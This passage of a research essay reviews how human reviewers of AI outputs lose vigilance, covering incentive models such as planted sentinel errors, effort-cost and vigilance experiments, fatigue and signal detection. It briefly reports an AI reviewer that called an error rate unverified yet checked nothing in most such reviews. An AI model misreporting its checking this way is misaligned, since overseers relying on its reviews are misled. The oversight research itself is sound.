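*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that the problem extends well beyond a fixed payment for each correct output. In its model, the reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, at a cost *c*(*e*), and finds an AI error with probability *q*(*e*). Extra effort brings diminishing returns at a rising cost. The employer cannot see the effort, and pay cannot be negative.

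Their theorem for linear pay covers pay that rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs. It assumes the reviewer is risk-neutral, caring only about average earnings. To keep effort above any fixed minimum, expected pay must be at least *C*/*p*, where *C* is a constant that depends on the minimum. The required pay therefore grows without limit as errors become rarer and *p* approaches zero.

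Their general theorem covers any pay rule that depends only on which outputs are correct and never pays less when more are correct. This includes bonuses for reaching an accuracy target, pay for agreeing with other reviewers, and rewards for accuracy on a random sample of ordinary outputs. Under any such rule, expected pay must be at least μ⁻¹(*C* log(1/*p*)), where μ converts money into its value to the reviewer and μ⁻¹ converts it back. Effort can raise accuracy by at most *p*, so as accuracy approaches 100%, pay must rise more steeply with accuracy to reward the same effort. Adding up these increases gives the logarithm.

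Both minimums grow without limit as the error rate *p* approaches zero, but at very different speeds. When *p* falls from 1% to 0.01%, 1/*p* grows a hundredfold, while log(1/*p*) only doubles. So for a risk-neutral reviewer, the general theorem does not rule out a pay rule much cheaper than a fixed sum per correct output.

Yin and colleagues use the example *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2. A risk-neutral reviewer who earns *R* for each correct output chooses the effort that maximises *R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2, which is *e* = *Rp*. To get an effort of 0.5 when *p* is 0.01, the employer must pay 50 per correct output, although a payment of only 0.125 would compensate the reviewer for the effort itself.

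The general proof requires one pay rule to work at every error rate, and an employer who knows the error rate can do better. In the same example, the employer could offer a prize of about 82 for a batch of 100 outputs with no errors. The reviewer would again choose an effort of 0.5, win about 61% of the time, and earn about 0.50 per output on average. But the employer would have to check that all 100 outputs were correct, which is the work it hired the reviewer to do. The batches would also have to grow as the AI improved, to about 10,000 outputs at an error rate of 0.01%.

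Yin and colleagues propose paying for performance on sentinel items, outputs with known errors placed among the real ones. Each output is a sentinel with probability ρ, and the reviewer earns a bonus *b* for correcting it. The reviewer doesn't know which outputs are sentinels, and chooses the effort at which:

ρ μ(*b*) *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

The left side is the expected gain from slightly more effort, and the right side is the cost of that effort. With a 5% sentinel rate and a bonus of 10, the reviewer in the example again chooses an effort of 0.5 and corrects half the sentinels. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per output, compared with about 50 for accuracy pay. The expected bonus stays at 0.25 however accurate the AI becomes, because the AI's error rate does not appear in the equation.

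The simple checking rule gives a similar answer. Suppose a reviewer has no other stake, finds 60% of the planted errors and values the effort of a check at $0.30. If 5% of outputs are sentinels, the bonus for each planted error found must exceed $10 to make checking worthwhile. The employer then pays a little over $0.30 per output in bonuses, close to the value of the reviewer's effort. These figures leave out base pay and the expense of making sentinels. In simulations with survey data, Yin and colleagues' full method cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80%, but the simulated reviewers followed the model's assumptions exactly.

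### When the reviewer has other options

Some people can do the work themselves instead of reviewing the AI's version. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much work to give to an AI and how hard to check it. Workers differ in how efficiently they do the task by hand and in how many AI errors they find for a given effort. In the model, a worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing, so two workers who differ only slightly in checking ability can make opposite choices.

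In the paper's example, workers succeed at 75% of tasks by hand and the AI succeeds at 65%. Efficiency and checking ability both range from 0 to 1. By the paper's formulas, a worker with an efficiency of 0.8 does everything by hand if their checking ability is just below 0.35. An equally efficient worker whose checking ability is just above 0.35 delegates everything to the AI, spends about three-quarters of the maximum effort on checking, and finds about 35% of the AI's errors. This second worker spends less effort overall than the first but succeeds at slightly fewer tasks, about 74%.

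The jump occurs between working by hand and delegating. Among workers who delegate, checking increases gradually with ability. At an efficiency of 0.5, workers with a checking ability below about 0.18 don't check at all, and those at 0.25 find about 15% of errors. The model therefore gives no reason to expect a small difference in ability to cause a sudden collapse in checking among people who only review.

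In this model, raising the worker's reward for success can improve or reduce the quality of their work, depending on their abilities. Better AI can lead people who work efficiently by hand but are poor at checking to delegate without checking at all.

Reviewers may also be able to reject an output without reading it. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers who can trust a piece of research, verify it or ignore it. If verification takes too much effort, it is never the best choice, and readers choose between trusting and ignoring. A warning that an AI makes many mistakes could therefore lead readers to reject all its outputs instead of checking more of them.

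### How well the assumptions hold

In the employer's calculations, reviewers know the error rate. Lijo's experiment, which also used an AI reviewer, shows how much a false belief about that rate can affect checking. When 30% of drafts contained a wrong figure but the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures than when it knew the true rate, and it let an error through in 22.5% of drafts instead of none. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with that instruction, it called the rate unverified but checked nothing.

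Qi and Wang reach a related conclusion in a theoretical model of workers who use AI. If workers judge the AI's ability correctly, better AI improves the joint result, because they can spend the saved effort on more projects. If they overrate it, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range of ability a more capable AI makes the joint result worse. If they underrate it, the result still improves, but more slowly. These workers care about the total reward from all their projects, whereas the reviewer in the simple rule can do harm even with correct beliefs, because someone else bears most of the loss.

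People may have little chance to correct their beliefs. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that people mostly consult language models about things they don't already know, which makes mistakes hard for them to notice. Some questions also never get a definite answer.

Detection probability is also unlikely to stay fixed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that inspectors miss rare errors disproportionately often, and that even motivated reviewers have limited capacity. If *d* falls as *p* falls, the required stake rises faster than 1/*p*, and reviewers who do check will catch a smaller share of errors. Detection can be very low even when errors are common. Huang and colleagues applied their model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with AI help, and the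 AI alone matched them on 36.8%. On the model's assumptions, the clinician found only about 9% of the AI's errors. With a $20 stake and a $0.30 check, such a reviewer would stop checking once the error rate fell to about 16%.

The model assumes that reviewers are selfish, but conscientious reviewers also stop checking once errors are rare enough. They might value each caught error at $100 instead of $20, but the rule still multiplies that value by the error rate. However, a reviewer for whom approving unread work feels as bad as losing $0.35 will make a $0.30 check however accurate the AI is. Professional pride in the checking itself could therefore solve the contracting problem, but employers cannot assume that the mix of reviewers will stay the same. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models academic peer reviewers who can decline a request, accept it and work, or accept it and let AI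 do most of the work. In this model, once AI is good enough, less conscientious people who used to decline begin to accept, and average effort falls.

Sentinels work only if reviewers cannot recognise them before making an effort to check. Yin and colleagues show that effort on ordinary outputs depends on how likely a reviewer thinks it is that such an output is a sentinel. In their example, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4 if that perceived probability falls from 5% to 4%, and to zero if reviewers can always tell sentinels from ordinary outputs. Genuine past AI errors are the hardest sentinels to recognise, while artificial errors can look unnatural. An artificial error can still work if finding it takes as much careful reading as finding a real one. Planting errors without damaging reviewers' trust in the system is a separate problem.

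How much people care about money is also uncertain. When Yin and colleagues simulated reviewers who responded to bonuses only 25% to 75% as strongly as the employer expected, effort fell in proportion but did not disappear. An employer that overestimated the response would get less checking than it paid for, but bonuses would still increase checking.

The table gives the model's predictions for the five features of review work. The examples start from the same illustrative reviewer, who has a $20 stake, a detection probability of 0.6 and a checking cost of $0.30. This reviewer stops checking when the error rate is below 2.5%.

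| Feature | What it changes | Prediction | Illustrative example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | The stake | A larger stake in each error keeps reviewers checking at lower error rates. Higher pay that doesn't depend on the verdict has no effect. | With a $40 stake, checking stops below 1.25%. |
| Checking cost | The cost of each check | Reviewers first skip outputs that take a lot of effort to check but seem no riskier than the rest. | If a check costs $0.15, checking stops below 1.25%. |
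| Fatigue | The checking cost, and perhaps detection | Lapses increase during a session, starting with the outputs that seem safest. A large enough stake restores checking, unless the reviewer has reached a limit of capacity. | If the cost doubles, checking stops below 5%. If detection also falls to 0.4, it stops below 7.5%. |
| Visibility of errors | Detection, the stake and what reviewers learn | Errors that a check easily reveals encourage checking. Silent defects allow lapses to continue, because they don't correct the reviewer's beliefs and nobody may trace them back. | If detection rises to 0.9, checking stops below about 1.7%. |
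| The AI's past accuracy | The estimated error rate | A long run of good outputs leads reviewers to stop. They don't notice a later decline unless an error surfaces or they still make occasional checks. | Checking stops after 39 outputs that seem correct. At an estimated error rate of 0.1%, it continues only if the stake exceeds $500. |

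## Laboratory measurements of what mental effort costs

The examples so far use a made-up cost of $0.30 per check. Psychologists have measured such costs for other kinds of mental work. Westbrook and colleagues used the N-back task, in which people compare each letter with the one N places earlier. Participants had 1.5 seconds to respond to each letter, and a run of 64 letters took the same time whatever the value of N, so raising N made the task harder without making it longer.

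The participants were 25 younger adults, aged 18 to 30, and 25 older adults, aged 63 to 88. After practising each level three times, they made a series of choices between repeating the 1-back, for $1.00 at first, and repeating a harder level for $2.00. The offer for the 1-back went up after each choice of the harder level and down after each choice of the 1-back. Each change was half the size of the one before, so six choices were enough to find the amount at which the person was indifferent. The experimenters then picked one of the choices at random and had the participant do the level chosen four more times for the agreed pay, which gave people a reason to answer honestly.

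On average, the younger adults valued $0.98 for the 1-back the same as $2.00 for the 4-back, so they would give up $1.02 to avoid the harder task. The older adults valued $0.40 for the 1-back the same as $2.00 for the 4-back, so they would give up $1.60.

People make more mistakes at harder levels, so participants might have been avoiding failure rather than effort. But higher load still lowered the value of an offer after Westbrook and colleagues controlled for accuracy and response time. Older adults also did about as well on the 3-back as younger adults did on the 4-back, yet they discounted the 3-back more than younger adults discounted the 4-back. Pay depended on maintaining effort rather than on scores, so participants had less reason to worry about errors.

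A second experiment, with 17 younger and 16 older adults, offered $1 and $5 for the harder levels. The 3-back reduced the value of the $1 offer by $0.40 and the value of the $5 offer by $1.93. This seems to conflict with the simple checking rule, which subtracts the same cost *k* whatever the pay. If the cost of effort grows with pay, an organisation should measure it at the rates its reviewers earn.

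### Putting a price on a check

The same procedure could put a dollar value on the effort of checking an AI output. Reviewers would first practise glancing over batches of ten outputs and checking batches of ten properly. They would then choose between glancing at another batch for a smaller sum and checking one for $5. If a reviewer ended up indifferent between $2 for glancing and $5 for checking, the extra effort of checking would be valued at $3 per batch, or $0.30 per output. Repeating the procedure with longer outputs, or with a better tool for reading them, would show how much each change affects that value. Pay should not depend on finding errors, because reviewers who doubted their own skill might then avoid checking for fear of earning less, which would make it seem more effortful than it is.

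Researchers have adapted the procedure to other work. *Make it worth it* used it to compare learning four words with learning two. In *Temporal dynamics of effort discounting*, Yang and Holroyd (2026) used it for typing words backwards. They replaced the easy task with doing nothing, which is closer to accepting an output unread. They also varied when the work was due, while promising all payment a month later. In their N-back experiment with 45 people, £2 for the 6-back was worth about 18p more when the work was a week away than when it was due at once. The delay made no clear difference for the 1-back to the 4-back. Reviewers who are asked on Monday how thoroughly they will check a difficult output on Friday may therefore promise too much.

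The original procedure never let anyone choose harder work for less money. In *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load*, Zerna, Scheffel and colleagues (2023) first asked 116 people which of two levels they would prefer at equal pay, then measured how much more pay they would need to choose the other. The 1-back was preferred by 71 people, while 40 preferred a harder level and 5 had no clear favourite. When asked for their main reason, 34.5% said they wanted to avoid effort and 22.4% wanted a challenge. The sums were hypothetical, so no one had to give up real money for a challenge. If some reviewers prefer checking to glancing, they would accept less pay to check, which makes their checking cost negative, but the original procedure would record it as roughly zero.

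### When effort makes no difference

Unlike discounting studies, which measure what people choose before they start work, three Stroop studies by Frömer and colleagues measured how hard people worked once they had started. The studies varied reward and efficacy separately. In the first two, a picture before each word showed the reward ($0.10 or $1.00) and the efficacy, meaning whether the participant's speed and accuracy would decide if they got it. When performance didn't count, a random draw paid out about as often, so efficacy could change while the chance of winning stayed about the same. The third study used four levels of reward and four of efficacy.

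| Study | People | Time saved with higher reward | Time saved with higher efficacy | Extra effect of reward when efficacy is higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21 | 9.8 ms | 14.9 ms | 9.8 ms (not significant) |
| 2 | 44 | 5.0 ms | 5.9 ms | 9.2 ms |
| 3 (slopes over four levels) | 35 | 7.0 ms | 3.9 ms | 2.3 ms |

These effects are tiny. A correct response in the second study took about 650 milliseconds, so a tenfold increase in reward made people less than 1% faster on average. Accuracy barely changed.

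The last column is the most relevant to review. In the second study, the estimates imply that the larger reward saved about 10 milliseconds when performance counted and almost nothing when it didn't. A bigger bonus should likewise do little to motivate a reviewer whose objections change nothing. If *a* is the chance that someone acts on an objection, the checking rule becomes *p* × *d* × *a* × *S* > *k*. If managers act on only half of the objections, the illustrative reviewer stops checking below an error rate of 5% instead of 2.5%, and if they act on none, no stake is large enough to make checking worthwhile. This assumes that the reviewer gains only when the error gets fixed. A bonus for reporting a real error, whether or not the manager acts on it, would avoid the problem.

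However, participants kept working fairly hard even when they knew their performance didn't count. Frömer and colleagues suggest that people may dislike errors for their own sake, or may have learned from life that effort usually helps. The conditions also changed from one word to the next, and adjusting effort that often may itself take effort. *The Cost of Regulating Effort* supports this last explanation, since reward cues affected performance more when they stayed valid for longer. A reviewer whom managers have ignored for months could therefore withdraw much more effort than a participant who learns that the next word doesn't count. The second study also excluded 9 of its 53 recruits for poor accuracy, and these may have included the people who cared least. For both reasons, the studies are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a real job.

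### Rewarding success and penalising errors

Participants in those studies could win money but not lose it. Leng, Yee and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, added a penalty for mistakes. In an online experiment, they gave 32 people intervals of 8 to 12 seconds in which to answer as many Stroop items as they liked. Each correct answer earned 1 or 10 cents, and each wrong one cost 1 or 10 cents. With the larger reward, people answered faster and were just as accurate. With the larger penalty, they were slower and more accurate, and gave fewer correct answers per second. A second experiment with 65 people found the same pattern.

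Leng and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to answer. People can gather it faster by concentrating harder, and they can also demand more of it before they answer. The best combination is the one that maximises:

(*G* × share correct − *L* × share wrong) / time per answer − *w* × *v*²

*G* is the gain from a correct answer, *L* is the loss from a wrong one, *v* is the speed of gathering evidence, and *w* sets the penalty for concentrating. A larger gain makes time more valuable, so the best strategy is to concentrate harder and answer sooner, while a larger loss favors waiting for more evidence.

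By this logic, reviewers who earn money for each correct verdict will speed up, and those who lose money for each missed error will spend longer checking. But speeding up is riskier in review than in the Stroop task. With four possible colours, a guess is right only a quarter of the time, so even fast answers require attention, whereas a reviewer paid for each correct verdict can do well by approving an accurate AI's outputs unread. A reviewer who loses money only for wrong approvals can reject everything doubtful without checking it, so the employer would need to penalise wrong rejections too.

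Yee, Prater Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment*, repeated the task with 94 people in a brain scanner. Larger penalties again made people slower and more accurate, but this time larger rewards made them somewhat less accurate as well as faster. Participants also rated the high-penalty rounds as less pleasant and more difficult, although the items were no harder. If reviewers react similarly, a penalty will make checking feel harder and less pleasant as well as raising the stakes, so some of its benefit will be lost. However, Leng and colleagues estimated that people gave more weight to a penalty than to an equal reward, so a fairly small penalty might be enough.

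### Who avoids effort

Demand-selection tasks measure how much people avoid mental effort, without offering money for harder work. Participants repeatedly choose between two patterns, and each choice reveals a number. The number's colour determines whether they judge it as odd or even, or as above or below five. The rule switches on 90% of trials with one pattern and on 10% with the other, which makes the second pattern easier. Participants have to discover this difference themselves.

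In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people chose the easier pattern 65% of the time. *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice* found a much stronger preference when people chose between two visual tasks, one using a simple colour cue and the other requiring a judgment of number. They chose the easier task 87% of the time, and 46 of the 50 participants chose it more than half the time. A team that lets reviewers pick outputs from a shared queue should probably expect the most demanding ones to wait longest, even if nobody deliberately avoids them.

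People differ widely in how much they avoid effort. Some of Westbrook and colleagues' participants chose the 1-back every time, while others always chose the harder level. Participants who scored higher on Need for Cognition, a questionnaire about enjoying demanding thought, discounted rewards less for the effort involved, but the scores accounted for only 10% of the variation. Yang and Holroyd found no such link in their first two experiments, but in both, people who found the task more fun placed a higher value on rewards that required it.

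Ability seems to matter too, though the evidence conflicts. In *Short-Term Memory Capacity Predicts Willingness to Expend Cognitive Effort for Reward*, working memory explained more of people's willingness to choose harder work than mood or stress did. But among the 811 people in the demand-selection study, those with higher IQs avoided the harder pattern slightly more (a correlation of 0.21). They may have been quicker to notice which pattern was easier. Mækelæ, Klevjer and colleagues (2023), in *Is it cognitive effort you measure?*, point out that people who notice the difference avoid the harder pattern more.

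Mækelæ and colleagues also tested whether different measures of effort correlate. Across six studies with 663 people, they compared effort discounting, demand selection and a set of reasoning problems, many of which had a tempting wrong answer. No two measures had an average correlation above 0.1. The correlation between discounting and demand selection was 0.06.

Two unreliable tests can correlate weakly even if they measure the same trait. When people repeated the tests, their scores correlated at 0.80 for discounting and 0.54 for demand selection, although these figures come from only 27 and 39 people. This much unreliability would shrink a true correlation by about a third. Correcting for it raises the correlation between the two tests from 0.06 to only about 0.10, so they seem to measure mostly different things.

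Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, found a similar mismatch in 72 volunteers. They estimated how much each person disliked effort from ratings and choices about everyday tasks, such as filling in a form or climbing stairs. These estimates did not correlate significantly with the cost of effort when the same people squeezed a handgrip for money. The handgrip measures only physical effort, and *Major depression symptom severity associations with willingness to exert effort* found no conclusive evidence either way on whether mental and physical effort costs are related. When Jaffré and colleagues repeated their tests after four weeks, the estimates from ratings and choices correlated at 0.53 with the earlier ones, but a measure of how quickly each person tired on the handgrip correlated at only 0.18.

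An employer therefore can't use a memory game to identify the applicants who will keep checking. It would have to measure how burdensome each applicant finds checking during the review work itself, and do so more than once. The effects of difficulty on the average person are much better established than any ranking of individuals.

### From letters to code and arguments

People who avoid the hard task in a discounting experiment do so openly and give up the larger payment, whereas a reviewer who approves an output without reading it usually still receives full payment. The experiment can therefore estimate how much money someone would give up to avoid a check, but not whether they would skip the check and let others believe they had done it.

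Participants also know how much each option pays, and they have learned from practice how hard each one is. Westbrook and colleagues gave them a score after each practice run. Reviewers, however, have to guess what a check is worth, and they find out how hard a program or an argument is only by reading it. While reading, they must also decide which steps to trace and which to take on trust. Leng and colleagues call for tests of other tasks, including ones where people must learn from feedback that the rewards have changed.

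A Stroop answer takes less than a second and an N-back run takes a few minutes, so neither task can show how the effort of checking changes over a working day. Understanding also doesn't build up in these tasks as it does in reading. The fortieth letter in an N-back run is about as hard as the tenth, but a reviewer who has worked out how the first half of a program fits together may find the second half easier, or may discover that it contradicts the first and have to start again.

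## Laboratory studies of long watches, fatigue and rare errors

In 1943, Norman Mackworth set out to learn why airborne radar operators in the British Air Force were missing German submarines. As Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, he recreated the operators' conditions in a laboratory, where people watched a clock hand move in regular steps and reported the rare double jumps. During a two-hour watch, their detection rate dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly.

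Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare targets the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective monitoring matches the steep part of Mackworth's curve. But the curve alone cannot show whether the observers had become unable to pay attention or had stopped finding it worthwhile.

### What a falling detection rate can mean

Someone who misses more targets late in a watch may have become worse at recognising them, less willing to report them, or less likely to look. Signal detection theory separates the first two explanations. Sensitivity, written *d*′, measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before rejecting an output, so a reviewer with a stricter criterion accepts more of the AI's outputs.

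If *H* is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer rejects, and *F* is the share of correct outputs the reviewer rejects, then:

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

criterion = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. In the invented example below, a reviewer catches 84% of errors at first, and any one of three changes reduces that to 69%.

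| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Calculated *d*′ | Calculated criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Lower sensitivity | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Stricter criterion | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Accepts 18% of outputs unread | 69% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.3 |

The last row shows how skipping can mislead an analyst. The formulas assume the reviewer looked at everything, so they give a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although neither changed. Researchers can detect skipping by including targets so obvious that anyone paying attention would catch them. Quitting partway through an output has a similar effect, and reading times can help reveal it.

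Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who must spot inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity (how well they tell faulty outputs from sound ones) from their criterion (how much evidence they need before flagging an output). Training or clearer evidence might raise sensitivity, while a reviewer with a strict criterion may need assurance that they will not be penalized for false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, makes the related point that a single accuracy score does not show whether an overseer has become better at spotting errors or just more suspicious.

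Long watches seem to affect the criterion and lapses of attention more consistently than sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one study that found changes in all three, and later studies that found reliable changes only in the criterion and lapses. A 2026 experiment by McCarley and colleagues, cited by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) in *Advances in vigilance research*, found no change in sensitivity. These results give an effort account some support, because the observers could apparently still recognise the targets. But a stricter criterion need not mean less effort, since people may instead have learned that targets are rare.

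### Why attention fades

*Examining the Role of Task Requirements* (Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues, 2018) sets out the main explanations for why attention declines during a long watch. According to resource depletion theory, attention draws on a limited supply that runs down with use and recovers with rest. According to mindlessness theory, an underload account, monotony lets people fall into a routine and their thoughts drift. Under Kurzban and colleagues' opportunity-cost model, attention declines because the watch becomes less worthwhile than other things, not because a supply runs out.

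Resource-control theory combines parts of the others. In this theory, the mind tends to wander by default, and keeping it on the task takes executive control, which weakens over time. Gartenberg and colleagues describe this control as becoming depleted, while other researchers group the theory with those that reject depletion. The table lists tests that could distinguish between the explanations.

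| Explanations | Test | Predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depletion and underload | Make the watch more demanding | Depletion predicts a faster decline, and underload a slower one. |
| Depletion and opportunity cost | Offer a large reward late in the watch, without a rest | Depletion predicts little recovery, and opportunity cost a full one. |
| Depletion and resource control | Include some very obvious targets | Depletion predicts that people lose the faint targets first. Resource control predicts more misses of obvious ones too. |
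| Underload and opportunity cost | Keep the task equally dull but leave people their phones | Only opportunity cost predicts a faster decline. |
| Underload and resource control | Make the watch more demanding without making it more interesting | Underload predicts a slower decline. Resource control predicts a faster one, because staying focused takes more control. |
| Opportunity cost and resource control | Keep a large reward available for a long time | Opportunity cost predicts that attention holds up. Resource control predicts that it eventually slips. |

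Some of the best-known evidence for depletion is that performance usually falls faster when people must compare what they see with something held in memory. Gartenberg and colleagues suspected that time limits caused this, since using memory takes longer. Their 57 participants watched pairs of letters for 40 minutes, and only 40 of the 1,200 pairs required a response. Performance fell faster in the memory version only when the analysis counted slow responses as misses.

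Eye tracking showed that people took longer to move between the letters and to respond. Gartenberg and colleagues attribute this to microlapses, interruptions of tens of milliseconds that become more frequent over time. A tired reviewer with no deadline might therefore catch the same errors more slowly, while one with a quota would miss some.

### Rewards that hold attention

In an experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues, people's performance declined over two hours of work. When the experimenters then offered a reward, performance recovered, as did the widening of the pupils in response to each item, a sign of arousal. Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) cite this result in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*. In their own earlier work, however, people rewarded throughout a task performed better overall, but their performance declined just as fast as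 without rewards.

The researchers suspected that the reward motivated people less as the task went on because less money remained to be won. To test this, they showed people photographs that faded into one another every 0.8 seconds. Participants pressed a key for each city and did not press for mountains, which made up one photograph in ten. They started each run with $18. In one version, they lost $0.25 for each mistaken press. In the other, they lost the full $18 if they pressed for one specially marked mountain, which they believed could appear at any time but always appeared after ten minutes.

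With small losses, sensitivity fell by 0.07 to 0.08 per minute, whether people did that version first or second. With the single large loss, the results depended on practice. Sensitivity held steady for ten minutes in all three groups of 18 people who did this version second. Among the two groups who did it first, sensitivity fell by about 0.1 per minute in one and showed no significant decline in the other.

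Esterman and colleagues conclude that a constant prospect of loss can keep attention from drifting, at least in a practised task. But the stake on each photograph may have risen during the run. A 12-minute run contains about 90 mountains. If participants expected the marked mountain to be among them, a careless press risked an average of $0.20 at the start and $1.20 after ten minutes, when about 15 mountains remained. This rise could have offset the increasing effort of staying attentive. People on their second run would also have known better how long it would last, which might explain why practice mattered.

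When money removes a decrement without any rest, the observers must still have been able to do the task, so their earlier decline is easier to explain as reduced effort. A decrement that money only shrinks is compatible with either reduced effort or lost capacity. Suppose detection falls from 90% to 60% without a bonus and to 75% with one. The remaining 15-point drop might reflect lost capacity that no payment could restore, or the bonus might have been too small. A larger bonus would help to decide, because recovery that levelled off well below 90% would suggest a limit on capacity.

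Defenders of depletion can explain even a full recovery, since people may hold back some of their capacity at first and use it when the reward arrives. If so, the recovery should fail once the watch is long enough to exhaust the reserve, so a ten-minute task is a weak test of depletion.

### Telling people how they are doing

Feedback might also keep people attentive. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) had students watch for a zero among ordinary and backward letter Ds, each shown for 0.04 seconds. Everyone had a ten-second pause after every 90 characters. Half the students saw an accuracy score during the pause, and the others saw only a countdown.

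In the first experiment, with 595 students and a nine-minute task, sensitivity fell by 0.17 per block without feedback and by 0.03 with it. Part of the difference arose because students who received feedback improved early in the task. From the second block to the last, both groups declined, but the feedback group declined less. In the second experiment, 99 students did a task twice as long, and feedback again reduced the decline but did not remove it.

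Robison and colleagues argue that depletion can explain why feedback improves performance overall, since people may commit more of their capacity to the task, but they think a slower decline is harder to explain this way. This is reasonable, though defenders of depletion can again appeal to a reserve, and Robison and colleagues acknowledge a version of that reply. Their study also lacked very obvious targets, which would have helped separate lapses from a true loss of sensitivity.

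The third experiment was designed to test whether feedback works by motivating people or by helping them notice their own decline. Some of its 281 students received feedback only in the first half, to see whether the benefit lasted. But feedback had no effect in any condition, and all the groups declined. These students came from a more selective university and did better on reasoning tests than those in the earlier experiments. An unplanned analysis found that feedback helped people with lower scores most and those with the highest scores hardly at all. The change of university might also have mattered in other ways.

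Participants reported the same motivation with and without feedback, which is some evidence against the idea that feedback works as a reward. But Robison and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which false feedback helped, and it cannot have helped by telling people how well they were doing. In AI review, true scores are hard to obtain because an organisation can score a reviewer's accuracy only on outputs whose errors it already knows.

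### Fatigue and rest

Fatigue can also change which tasks people are willing to take on. Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2021), in *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice*, modelled this with physical effort. In a brain scanner, 36 people chose 216 times between resting for 1 credit and squeezing a handgrip for 6 to 10 credits. The model gives the value of squeezing as:

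value = *R* − *F* × *k* × *E*²

Here *R* is the reward, *E* is the level of effort and *k* is how much the person dislikes effort when fresh. *F* is fatigue, which starts at 1. In an invented example, the reward is 8 and *k* × *E*² is 4. Squeezing is then worth 4 to a fresh person, who prefers it to a rest worth 1. Once fatigue doubles to 2, squeezing is worth 0, so the person rests.

Fatigue in this model has two parts. Work increases both, but a short rest reduces only the recoverable part. The other part, which the researchers call unrecoverable, keeps growing throughout the task, though sleep or a long break might remove it.

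Müller and colleagues first estimated *k* from 75 choices, only a tenth of which required people to squeeze, to keep them fresh. They then estimated how fast each kind of fatigue grew and how fast rest reduced the recoverable kind, choosing the three rates that made each person's later choices most probable. The model with both kinds of fatigue predicted choices better than models with one or neither, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. It also best fit tiredness ratings from another 40 people. Müller and colleagues could not fully rule out boredom as the source of the slow-growing kind.

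Matthews, Pisauro and colleagues (2023), in *Computational mechanisms underlying the dynamics of physical and cognitive fatigue*, extended the approach to mental arithmetic. They analysed data from 40 people who repeatedly chose between a calculation with six numbers and a rest, in which they only added zeros. Participants rated their fatigue after each round, before seeing whether they had succeeded. The researchers fitted the choices and ratings together by minimising the combined prediction error.

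The best model for arithmetic again included both kinds of fatigue, but it also had to include the effect of mistakes. After a wrong answer, people felt more tired and became less willing to take on hard calculations. In this model, the growing reluctance came from failures and not directly from the fatigue ratings. If review works the same way, a reviewer who keeps failing to make sense of difficult code may give up sooner than one who reads just as much code successfully. The direction of cause is uncertain, though, because tired people may also make more mistakes.

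The evidence that a short rest relieves mental fatigue is weaker than the model suggests. In the handgrip version of the study, fatigue ratings fell by an average of 1.65 points out of 100 after a rest. In the arithmetic version, they rose by 0.21 points, which was not significantly different from the change after work. The rest in that version was a few seconds of adding zeros, which may have been too short or too tedious to feel like a rest.

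Other evidence on breaks is also mixed. The students in the study by Robison and colleagues had a ten-second pause about every minute and a half, but performance still declined among those who received no feedback. Esterman and colleagues cite one study in which breaks helped sustained attention and another that casts doubt on this. Even a clear benefit would not show that resources had recovered, because a break also relieves boredom. A better test would compare a rest with an equally long spell of different but demanding work. If changing the work helped as much as resting, an organisation could rotate its reviewers between tasks without losing working time.

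Fatigue may also make the same work feel harder. *Computational signatures of exertion and rest underlie moment-to-moment dynamics of subjective perceptions* reports that a model with recoverable and unrecoverable fatigue best predicted how effortful people found each squeeze of a handgrip. This supports the earlier assumption that checking becomes more effortful during a session, but the evidence comes from a physical task.

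### Why people miss rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even in short searches. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported this prevalence effect in 2005, and many later experiments have found it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of searches or fewer. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets appear in well under 1% of cancer screenings and airport baggage checks.

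Some of these misses could be the result of a sensible criterion. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best criterion depends on sensitivity, how common targets are, and the costs and benefits of each outcome. With an error rate of *p*, and no benefits beyond avoiding mistakes, the standard formula is:

best criterion = ln[((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)]/*d*′

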